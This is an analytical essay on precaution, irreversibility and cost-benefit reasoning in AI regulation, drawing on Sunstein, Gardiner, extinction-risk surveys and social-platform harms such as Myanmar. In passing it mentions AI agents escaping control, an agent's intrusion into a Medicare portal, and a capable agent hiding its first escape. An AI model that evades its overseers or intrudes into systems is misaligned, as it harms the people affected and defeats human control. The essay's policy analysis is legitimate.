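The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how strongly the firm wants to gamble, so it judges each policy by the worst result the policy could produce across all the possibilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no tax, cap or combination of the two has a better worst case than an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale that the regulator updates as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and the firm can do as it likes below the cap.

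If the firm knew nothing that the regulator didn't, the regulator could do no better than choose the scale itself, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the cap. A firm that is more willing to gamble than society stays below the cap only for reasons that would also persuade society, so its private knowledge cannot make the result worse than the guarantee.

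The second theorem shows that, when the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. If a regulator has no reason to give in, firms have less to gain from waiting for it to do so.

A regulator might let a developer offer a new AI agent to 10,000 customers for three months. If nothing serious happened, the cap would rise to 100,000, and otherwise it would stay at 10,000. The developer could not publish the model's weights under such a cap.

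The theorems do not determine whether the first cap should be 10,000 or ten million. That depends on how likely and how bad the regulator thinks the harm is, which insurers and courts also have difficulty estimating. The regulator must also be able to observe the scale of use, including use inside the company. The model contains only one firm, so it doesn't describe a race in which one developer's restraint gives another the lead.

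Scaling a technology more slowly can also give people time to make it safer, through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include this benefit, and the best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, set to account for it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo are nevertheless unconvinced by the best-known call for a pause, a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They say this call "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal by building them.

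That is true, but a good result does not show that the gamble was wise. If there had been a 10 percent chance of serious harm, a pause would have looked premature in hindsight nine times out of ten. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. That incident doesn't settle the matter, because it showed that powerful systems could cause real harm, but it also taught developers about weaknesses they might not have found during a pause, and Hugging Face survived it.

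### When the first sign is the catastrophe

Learning by deployment is useful in Gans's model because some of the damage is still avoidable when the signal arrives. Harmful tutors do $5 billion of damage in each of two periods, or $9.5 billion in total after discounting the second. A signal after the first period can prevent the remaining $4.5 billion.

Suppose instead that the whole $9.5 billion loss occurs at the first sign of harm, and that the technology is useless afterwards. The bound for reversible adoption then becomes 1.9/(9.5 + 0.9), or about 18 percent, compared with 32 percent when the signal came in time and 20 percent for a planner with nothing to learn. The signal is as clear as before, but it no longer changes any decision, because the planner can't avoid any of the loss once harm appears and would carry on anyway if none did.

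Schools in this example can still stop using the tutors whenever they like, but being able to reverse adoption is not enough. The harm also has to be reversible, or at least small enough to survive.

Some catastrophes give a warning first. Let s be the chance that the first sign of a dangerous technology is a survivable incident costing w, after which everyone stops using it. Otherwise, the first sign is a catastrophe costing D. Full deployment then pays if

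m < (1 + k)b/(sw + (1 − s)D + kb).

With b and k as before, let the warning cost $5 billion and the catastrophe $10 trillion.

| Chance that a survivable warning comes first (s) | Highest probability of danger at which full deployment pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32% |
| 99% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 0.19% |
| 0% | 0.019% |

Even a 1 percent chance that the catastrophe comes without warning lowers the acceptable probability of danger from about one in three to one in 56. If there is never a warning, the probability that the technology is safe must be more than 99.98 percent before anyone deploys it. That confidence has to come from tests, theory or experience with less dangerous systems, because deployment cannot provide it.

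A warning counts only if people notice it, understand it and can still act. A valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, but that warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. A warning about an open-weight model may come in time for people to strengthen their defences, but not for the developer to withdraw the model. All of this lowers s, even if dangerous technologies usually produce small incidents before large ones.

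The breaches of 2026 were warnings of this kind, but they are weaker evidence about a much more capable agent that could hide its first escape. A group planning an attack like the one on the station has a strong reason to avoid giving a warning.

Most platform harms were survivable when they first appeared. When a platform changed how it ranked posts and complaints rose, its engineers, users and regulators could still respond. It was therefore reasonable to learn from experience, although Gans notes that if platforms have damaged children's mental health, the damage is now hard to remedy because platforms are so widespread.

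Gans was writing mostly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he describes as "not unprecedented in recent history", rather than about catastrophes. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says that when a pause would teach nothing, there is no option but to push forward, unless "you are really worried". Most of the dispute over catastrophic harm falls within that exception.

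### The costs that precaution sinks

Precautions can be irreversible too. Suppose a law would make developers spend $5 billion on data centres that protect model weights from theft. There is an even chance that theft is a serious danger, and a study will show in a year whether it is. If it is, theft would cause $12 billion of damage without the new data centres. The expected damage is $6 billion, so building now looks worthwhile, but if developers build now and the study finds no danger, they cannot get the $5 billion back.

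If lawmakers wait for the study, there is still an even chance that developers will have to build, so the expected cost to them is $2.5 billion. The public also bears any damage in the meantime. Waiting is cheaper as long as less than about 42 percent of the possible damage would occur in that year. Option value therefore counts against early precaution here, but it would favour building at once if a single theft could do all the damage in the first week.

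Climate economists have compared the two kinds of irreversibility. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but money spent on a pollution control plant is also hard to recover if the damage turns out to be small. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* found that the environmental irreversibility mattered more in most of its cases. The option value of a precautionary policy was about half its opportunity cost. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and which irreversibility matters more probably depends on the measure. A developer can end a six-week pause at will, but a company that closes because of an expensive licence may never reopen.

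Another, more surprising objection to the idea that coming information favours caution today comes from *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000). In its model, people consume a good in two periods, and the good may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on total consumption, and scientists learn more about the toxicity before the second period. The question is whether the prospect of better science should make people consume less in the first period.

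The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much society should cut consumption now. It reduces the need for early sacrifices that may prove pointless, because society can adjust its later consumption to the real danger. But society will also expose itself more to the danger when the news is good, which makes the future riskier as seen from today and is a reason to prepare by cutting consumption now.

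Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence is the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain. If v is the utility of consumption, the condition is

−v‴/v″ > 2(−v″/v′).

In a common family of utility functions, an extra dollar loses the same fraction of its value each time income doubles. The condition for early precaution then holds only if that fraction is less than half. If an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much after income doubles, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume *more* of the suspect good now. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions for early precaution "quite restrictive but plausible", and adding an irreversibility constraint leaves the analysis basically unchanged.

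Arrow and Fisher's result is simpler because today's decision matters later only through the choices it leaves open. In the toxic good model, today's consumption also adds to later damage, as with carbon dioxide. Some AI harms may build up similarly, for instance if people gradually lose skills they leave to machines. For these harms, the prospect of better research is not necessarily a reason for regulators to restrict use now.

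The toxic good model does not justify risking a sudden catastrophe in this way, because its consumers always reach the second period, when they can read the new research and decide how much more to consume. If use in the first period could kill them, better research in the second would be no reason to take more risk in the first.

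## The case for precaution and the objections to it

Scientists sometimes confirm a danger only after it has caused damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. The entry uses the plural because people who favor precaution disagree about how much evidence should trigger action and how drastic the action should be.

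### Weak, moderate and strong forms

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard example of a weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. They can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much.

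Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* quotes two strong forms of the principle. Under the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities "should not proceed" unless people fully understand their potential adverse effects. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, whether or not the threatened harm is serious or irreversible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the declaration leaves open how much proof is enough, so critics are mistaken when they read it, as they often do, as requiring a developer to prove absolute safety.

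Under moderate forms of the precautionary principle, the response should be proportionate to the threat. The ethicist David Resnik, for example, supports reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. According to the British Academy's *Legal Aspects of the Precautionary Principle*, the EU has endorsed a moderate version, but its laws are not uniform. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined how the EU applies the principle. According to Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle*, some laws required good evidence of harm and imposed mild measures such as codes of practice, while others banned products on less evidence.

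The three forms would have different consequences for a model that might help amateurs make a chemical agent, as in the attack on the station.

| Form | What triggers it | What it would mean for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A serious or irreversible threat, even without full proof | Regulators may not cite missing proof as a reason to postpone cost-effective safeguards |
| Moderate | A plausible and serious threat | Regulators require tests and safeguards in proportion to the threat |
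| Strong | A possible harm that nobody has ruled out | The developer may not release the model until it has shown that the model is safe |

Real rules do not always fit on this scale. A duty to report near misses requires very little evidence of danger but is a mild remedy, while a ban that requires overwhelming evidence is drastic but rare. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that ranking precautionary principles by strength makes little sense.

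### Sunstein's two narrower principles

Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposes two narrower versions. One, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size or likelihood. Under this principle, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later, which applies the previous section's idea of option value to regulation. The argument assumes that better information will arrive, that officials will still be able to act on it, and that the option is worth its price.

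Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators take special precautions against worst cases. Sunstein bases it on the following premises:

- people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses;
- politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits lie in the distant future;
- sometimes nobody can say how likely the outcomes are.

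The premises about people and politicians describe mistakes, so if Sunstein is right about them, officials need help calculating expected harm properly but do not need a different rule. They need a different rule only when the probabilities are missing, because then they cannot calculate expected harm. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

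### When to prepare for the worst case

One rule for Knightian uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) illustrates it with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would choose the second.

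Maximin is much less sensible as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner, who draws on John Rawls's theory of justice, therefore limits it to decisions that meet four conditions:

- nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are;
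- the people deciding care little about what they might gain above the minimum that caution guarantees;
- the options that caution rules out could have unacceptable outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

A rule against AI models explaining how to make nerve agents meets these conditions fairly well, since hardly any user loses much from it. A halt to all frontier development does not meet the condition about gains. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that a society that spent heavily on every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left for hazards that are merely very bad but 90 percent likely.

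The case for precaution depends heavily on which outcomes count as realistic. Suppose that delaying AI development costs $1 trillion and a catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion. The table shows the results in trillions of dollars.

| | AI is safe anyway | The delay prevents a catastrophe | The delay lets a careless rival cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | −1 | −1 | −1,001 |
| No delay | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

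If officials leave out the careless rival, maximin favours the delay, whose worst result is a loss of $1 trillion. If they include the rival, it favours going ahead, whose worst loss is $1,000 trillion, compared with $1,001 trillion for the delay. Under minimax regret, officials instead compare each result with the best available in the same circumstances and choose the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. This rule also favours the delay without the rival, when the largest regret is $1 trillion for the delay and $999 trillion for going ahead. With the rival, it favours going ahead, because the largest regret for the delay rises to $1,001 trillion and the other figure stays the same.

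In *Maximin*, Sunstein says that maximin is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and AI is one of his examples. He would first ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

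### The argument from international law

Sunstein and Gardiner discuss what governments should do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI.

Druzin and colleagues note that experts disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction but generally agree that it is above zero. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty on AI, and that it now extends beyond the environment to any existential risk. They also argue that human rights law requires states to act, because the right to life obliges them to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though nobody has established how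 large that risk is.

The claim about the principle's legal status is the easiest to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* cites two scholars who found in 1997 that opinion was divided on whether the principle had become binding custom. It also cites a 2002 speech in which the American official John Graham said his government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn". A duty that the United States rejects would have limited effect on OpenAI or Anthropic.

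Almost any disaster one can describe has a probability above zero, so that standard also excludes very little. Gardiner requires a realistic threat, and the Rio Declaration limits the measures to cost-effective ones within a state's capabilities. A government could therefore accept the duty and still argue that it had already done enough. After Druzin and colleagues wrote, California passed SB 53, which covers models that evade their developers' control, though its threshold is far below extinction. Even if a court accepted Druzin and colleagues' whole argument, it would have to decide whether the duty meant publishing reports, licensing developers or halting development.

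### Inaction carries risks too

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects that strong precaution forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. One of his examples is a proposal to cut the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would kill more than 100 people a year, so precaution requires the stricter limit.

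But the stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Regulation can also kill people by making them poorer, with low-end estimates of one death for every $7 million spent. At that rate, the stricter limit would cause about 29 deaths a year, so precaution forbids it as well. Other researchers estimate one death per $50 million, which would mean four deaths a year, but someone guarding against the worst case has to use the estimate that gives more deaths.

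Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They notice losses more than missed gains and worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones. A voter who has read about escaped AI agents will find it easier to picture the next escape than to picture a patient whose treatment nobody discovered.

In the best reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a precautionary rule must specify a harm, a level of knowledge and a response, and must not also forbid that response. Suppose regulators require safeguards wherever credible evidence shows that something could kill hundreds of people. A developer would then have to block help with nerve agents. The rule would not forbid the block, because nobody has credible evidence that refusing such help could kill hundreds.

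A long halt to all AI development would have more trouble passing Steel's test. If there were credible evidence that AI could help contain a pandemic, the halt itself could lead to hundreds of deaths, and the same rule would count against the halt. Sunstein's objection is therefore much stronger against a general halt than against narrow safeguards. It does not affect the weak form, which he calls unobjectionable.

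### Deaths during a delay

Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but delays their access to good ones. Sunstein cites this "drug lag" as a familiar example of precaution causing deaths.

The number of deaths from a delay in AI depends on what AI would achieve. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, delaying it by a year would cost 600,000 lives. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would save lives on average if it cut the probability of extinction by more than

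600,000/8,000,000,000 = 0.0075 percentage points.

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to cut the probability by 0.375 percentage points, 50 times as much.

Deaths caused by delay are irreversible too, which weakens any argument for precaution that depends only on irreversibility. Delay may still be justified, because extinction would kill far more people. A supporter of precaution can also choose measures that do little harm to patients. Blocking help with nerve agents need not delay a cancer drug, though a safeguard will obstruct some useful research if it cannot distinguish toxicologists from poisoners.

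### Concentrated power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) raise a political objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that if governments use licences or limits on open-weight models to try to keep powerful AI out of dangerous hands, a few companies will control it. Those companies and the officials who supervise them would gain power, and society would come to depend on a few systems whose failure would affect everyone.

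Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from AI harms. It includes stronger cyber defences and obstacles at later stages of an attack, such as controls on dangerous materials. These defences also work against attackers who use an open-weight model or no AI at all.

A concentration of power can be hard to reverse. A legislature can repeal a licensing law in a day, but new developers might need years to challenge the companies that the law had protected from competition. Not every precaution concentrates power. SB 53's duty to publish safety frameworks, for example, does not limit the number of developers.

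Sunstein notes that resilience can itself count as precaution, so the disagreement is partly about which precautions to take. Better emergency medicine might halve the four hundred deaths in the station, which would justify funding it, but two hundred people would still die. Resilience cannot replace prevention if the harm leaves nobody able to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will suddenly become that dangerous, because they expect its effects to spread through the economy over decades. The breaches of 2026 are consistent with their view, since the victims recovered, but the breaches also showed that AI agents can cause trouble well before the public starts using them.

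### Earlier alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model about nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The 2023 call for a six-month pause also looks premature to some economists, as the previous section described. Advocates of precaution have misjudged other technologies too. Gardiner applied his argument to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar one about nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

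The record should also include warnings that were ignored. Besides asbestos, Sunstein cites a collection of case studies in which governments reacted too slowly to real risks, including sulphur dioxide and the petrol additive MTBE. The GPT-2 warning was more premature than wrong, since later models did make it easy to mass-produce deceptive text.

How many false alarms a society should tolerate depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If heeding an alarm costs $1 billion and ignoring a true one costs $100 billion, heeding alarms pays as long as more than one in 100 is true. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 false alarms in a row to show that the share of true ones is probably below one in 100, and the record of AI alarms is much too short for that. But a run of false alarms is still some reason to trust the people who raised them less, and this matters more when they ask for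 something expensive. Holding back GPT-2 for nine months cost far less than a pause in all frontier development would today.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

An earlier section valued eight billion lives at $80 quadrillion. On that valuation, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction justifies spending $80 million to remove it. If a thousand people each thought up a different route to extinction with that probability, the same reasoning would justify spending $80 billion. A rule against any option with a non-zero chance of catastrophe would be worse, because it would probably rule out every option.

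Supporters of precaution usually reply that it should apply only to threats that meet a minimum level of plausibility. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster lists several names for this condition, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Resnik would consider a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, for example because it resembles something that has happened before or follows from a well-supported theory. Even a very improbable threat could pass this test.

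A numerical cut-off is easier to apply, but it can let through many small risks that together far exceed it. If regulators ignored every risk below one in a million, a thousand projects with a risk of one in two million each would all pass, even though their combined risk would be about one in 2,000.

The objection is less relevant to AI than it seems, because many of the people who worry about AI catastrophe put its probability at several percent. If they are wrong, they have misjudged the probability, not given too much weight to a tiny one. The station attack easily passes Resnik's test, since people have used chemical weapons in public places before. But extinction through loss of control has no precedent, so its plausibility depends on a chain of reasoning that nobody has been able to test in full.

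### Unreliable estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable record of human extinctions. There is also no tested theory for calculating the risk, like the one used to predict an asteroid's path. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check how good that judgment is.

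Forecasts are difficult to check even for rare events that recur. Suppose the true probability of some disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year and a forecaster says 1 in 100. Forecasters are often scored by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. Overstating the risk a hundredfold worsens the average score by only about 0.0001.

Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. Treating all outcomes as equally likely does not help, because the probability then depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent. Dividing catastrophe into attacks, accidents and loss of control raises it to 75 percent without any new evidence.

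But leaving the risk out of the analysis amounts to treating it as zero, which is also an estimate. The legal scholar Daniel Farber warns that ignoring catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can quantify, such as runaway AI, could seriously distort a cost-benefit analysis. He supports using scenarios. Another approach is to work out how high the probability would have to be to change the decision.

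### A break-even calculation

Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it even if they cannot say which benefit within that range is most likely, because even the lowest exceeds the cost.

The same method applies to a delay in AI development. If the delay costs C and the catastrophe would cost L, the delay pays when it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than C/L. For a cost of $1 trillion and a loss of $1,000 trillion,

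$1 trillion/$1,000 trillion = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

A delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the probability from 5 to 4.8 percent, but not if the probability fell only to 4.95 percent.

Both the $1 trillion cost of delay and the $1,000 trillion loss are open to dispute. A trillion dollars is slightly less than 1 percent of annual world output, and a long halt might cost far more. If it cost $10 trillion, the break-even reduction would be a full percentage point. The $1,000 trillion loss is only $125,000 for each person alive. At $10 million per life, the break-even reduction for a $1 trillion delay would fall to 0.00125 percentage points.

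The reduction is the probability of catastrophe without the delay, multiplied by the share of that risk the delay removes. Experts disagree widely about the probability. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a larger survey by Grace and colleagues in late 2023, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave 0.38 percent.

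Some prominent figures gave higher numbers in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance that AI will eventually take control from humans at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

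The last column of the table gives the share of the risk that a delay costing $1 trillion would have to remove to break even, if the loss is $1,000 trillion.

| Source of the estimate | Probability of catastrophe | Share the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 26% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 3% | 3.3% |
| Median researcher in the 2023 survey | 5% | 2% |
| Hinton | 10–20% | 0.5–1% |
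| Amodei | 25% | 0.4% |

These estimates do not all cover the same event or period, and losing control of AI might do less harm than extinction. But the two tournament figures are for the same question, and they differ by a factor of eight. The delay would not be worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability below 0.1 percent, even if it removed the entire risk.

How much of the risk a delay would remove matters as much as the probability of catastrophe, but it receives much less attention. Suppose two people agree that the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent. One expects a year of safety research to remove a tenth of that risk, or 0.5 percentage points, which is five times the reduction needed to justify the delay. The other thinks developers would waste the year while a less careful rival caught up, so he expects no reduction or even an increase. A better estimate of the probability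 of catastrophe would not settle their disagreement.

Cheap precautions are easier to agree on. A safeguard that costs $1 billion is worth its cost if it reduces the probability by at least 0.0001 percentage points. Even on the superforecasters' estimate, that is only about 1/3,800 of the risk. Such safeguards fit Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

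Society might also choose to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk-avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. A simple way to apply it is to square the probability that all goes well. A 99.9 percent chance of safety then counts as about 99.8 percent, so a small risk of catastrophe weighs about twice as much, and the break-even reduction falls from 0.1 to about 0.05 percentage points. This changes the answer much less than the choice between the estimates in the table does.

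### What irreversibility adds

The break-even formula has no separate term for irreversibility, but the size of the loss already includes much of the effect of irreversibility. Suppose a disaster reduces output by $100 billion a year. If the economy recovers after one year, the loss is $100 billion. If it never recovers, the loss is about $2 trillion at a discount rate of 5 percent ($100 billion/0.05). A regulator who enters $2 trillion in the formula has already counted the loss as permanent, so adding a premium for permanence would count it twice.

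Sunstein (2010) complains in *Irreversibility* that irreversibility remains poorly defined, and this vagueness can lead to double counting. If people consider a loss worse because it is unique, the value they put on it can already reflect that, and giving the loss extra weight as irreversible would then count its uniqueness twice.

If two harms are equally large and equally likely, avoiding the irreversible one has extra option value, provided that waiting will teach people something they can use. Irreversibility also affects which rules can work. After a recoverable accident, a court can order repairs and a regulator can correct its mistake. If the harm is irreversible, nearly all the protection has to come from what people do beforehand, which is an argument for tests, licences and other preventive rules. Irreversibility does not determine how strict those rules should be or how much they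 should cost.

Irreversibility also does not settle whose losses count. Extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent all later generations from existing. Someone who gives those generations full weight might value the loss at thousands of times the figure for people now alive, which would lower the break-even probability by the same factor. If the loss is valued at $80,000 trillion for the living and a thousand times that for everyone, a reduction of about one in 80 million in the probability of extinction would justify a $1 trillion delay, and the problem of tiny probabilities would return.

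## Irreversible harms from social platforms and gradual harms from AI

Legislators could learn from most platform harms before writing rules, but some of the losses were permanent, so precaution may have been warranted in some cases. Whether anyone could have prevented the permanent losses in advance depends on the kind of loss.

### When users die

Charlotte, a 12-year-old Australian girl, died in 2024 after being bullied at school and on social media. Her family's appeals preceded Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝*, a report by 정 and 신 for the Korean broadcaster SBS.

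Although deaths are irreversible, a platform that changes a harmful feature after the first ones may save other users. Regulators can therefore learn from experience, though by then people have died. A check before launch would be better if it could find the danger.

Suppose a feature contributes to ten deaths a year among 100 million young users. A one-year trial with 100,000 of them has a 99 percent chance of ending without such a death. Testers would have to look for more common warning signs, such as bullying and lost sleep, which a trial of that size could measure well.

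Chatbots raise the same problem. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) mention a lawsuit that the family of a 14-year-old who died by suicide brought against Character.AI, and say that similar suits now make news almost weekly. Both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. They want AI companies to foresee, disclose and act on such risks.

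### Myanmar

In August 2017, after militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh within a year. In 2018, the UN's fact-finding mission reported that an estimate of 10,000 deaths was conservative and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

The mission found that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. It called the company's response "slow and ineffective". But it did not attribute a specific number of deaths to Facebook, and it asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

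Facebook commissioned BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to review the platform's impact in Myanmar, and published the review in November 2018. BSR concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence offline, and Facebook agreed. BSR also found that the platform had helped people there express themselves and organize.

Nobody knows how many of these deaths would have happened without Facebook. The army had planned and carried out attacks on minorities long before the platform existed. But there had been a warning in July 2014, when a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. Reuters later reported that in early 2015, only two people who reviewed posts for Facebook spoke Burmese.

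Facebook had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of 2018. If each cost $40,000 a year, hiring them in 2014 would have cost $4 million a year, or 0.03 percent of its revenue of about $12.5 billion. The total from 2014 to 2017 would have been $16 million. At the value of $10 million per life used earlier, the reviewers would have been worth their cost if they had prevented two deaths.

A regulator could have justified this precaution without predicting a genocide. For example, a rule could have barred platforms from growing beyond a million users in a country until they could review posts in its main languages. More reviewers might still have failed, because the army hid its involvement in pages it ran. It is also unclear who would have made the rule. If Myanmar's authorities had the power to license platforms, they could have used it against the Rohingya, so the rule would have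 had to come from the United States or Facebook itself.

Myanmar is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that platforms never warranted precaution. It supports placing a condition on platforms' growth, which is much narrower than requiring a licence for every new feature.

### Why nobody leaves alone

Adoption of a social platform can become hard to reverse even if no one has shown that it does harm. Suppose that using an app lowers the well-being of each pupil in a school by 6 points, through lost sleep and worry. Staying off it lowers a pupil's well-being by 10 points times the share of pupils who use it, because the pupil misses what the others are doing. When everyone uses the app, a pupil who quits alone loses 10 points instead of 6, so nobody quits. If they all quit together, each would be 6 points better off.

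A rule that removed a tenth of the pupils from the platform would not last, because they would lose 9 points by staying off and would return if they could. Pupils prefer to stay off only when use falls below 60 percent.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe this lock-in in Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*. People find it hard to leave Facebook if all their friends are there, and they cannot easily take their photos, posts and contacts with them. Lock-in helps explain Gans's remark that any harm platforms do to children now has no simple fix.

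In Sunstein's terms, lock-in is a loss of flexibility. This matters for precaution because a regulator can foresee lock-in without knowing what the harm will be. Economists had studied the network effects that can cause it in telephones and software for decades before Facebook existed.

### What a regulator could have done in 2010

Facebook reached 500 million users in July 2010, and Instagram launched that October. A regulator at the time would have known about online bullying and could have foreseen lock-in. It would have had little evidence about depression and none about video feeds that did not yet exist.

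It could have asked for an experiment. Platforms routinely run A/B tests, showing different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups. *How the DSA can enable a public science* (2025) calls these tests the gold standard and argues that independent researchers should be able to run them on large platforms, with consent and oversight.

If 10 percent of teenagers would have depression without a new service and 11 percent with it, researchers would need about 15,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But if part of the harm comes from classmates' use, the researchers must assign whole schools to have the service or go without it. Pupils at the same school tend to be similar, so each additional pupil adds less information. With 100 pupils per school and a modest similarity between them (an intraclass correlation of 0.02), the researchers would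 need about 44,000 pupils per group, or 880 schools in all.

That study would have been large but cheap compared with running a service for hundreds of millions of people. A staged launch was also practical, since Facebook had opened college by college from 2004. In a 2022 study, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used those dates and found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived at their college, but nobody had made that comparison while the choice about expansion was still open.

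An experiment in 2010 would have had limits. Some pupils would have joined from schools that were supposed to wait, and a one-year study could not have shown the effects of a childhood spent online. Instagram was also a different product then, which showed pictures in the order people posted them. Regulators would have needed a new test after each major design change, and would have had to decide which changes were major.

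AEI's *Regulating Social Media Safety* objects to treating platforms like toys, because the link between a platform's design and a user's injury is more complex than the physical chain of causes behind a toy accident. This is a good objection to strict product liability, but it is weaker against experimental evidence, because an experiment can show that a design raises the rate of harm even if nobody can explain every step.

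The regulator could also have made it easier for users to leave by requiring platforms to let them take their contacts elsewhere and message people on rival services. These rules would have been useful whichever harms appeared later, though they carry a privacy risk, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed. Schneier and Sanders recommend this kind of portability and interoperability for AI, along with stronger antitrust enforcement.

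### The dispute over acting earlier

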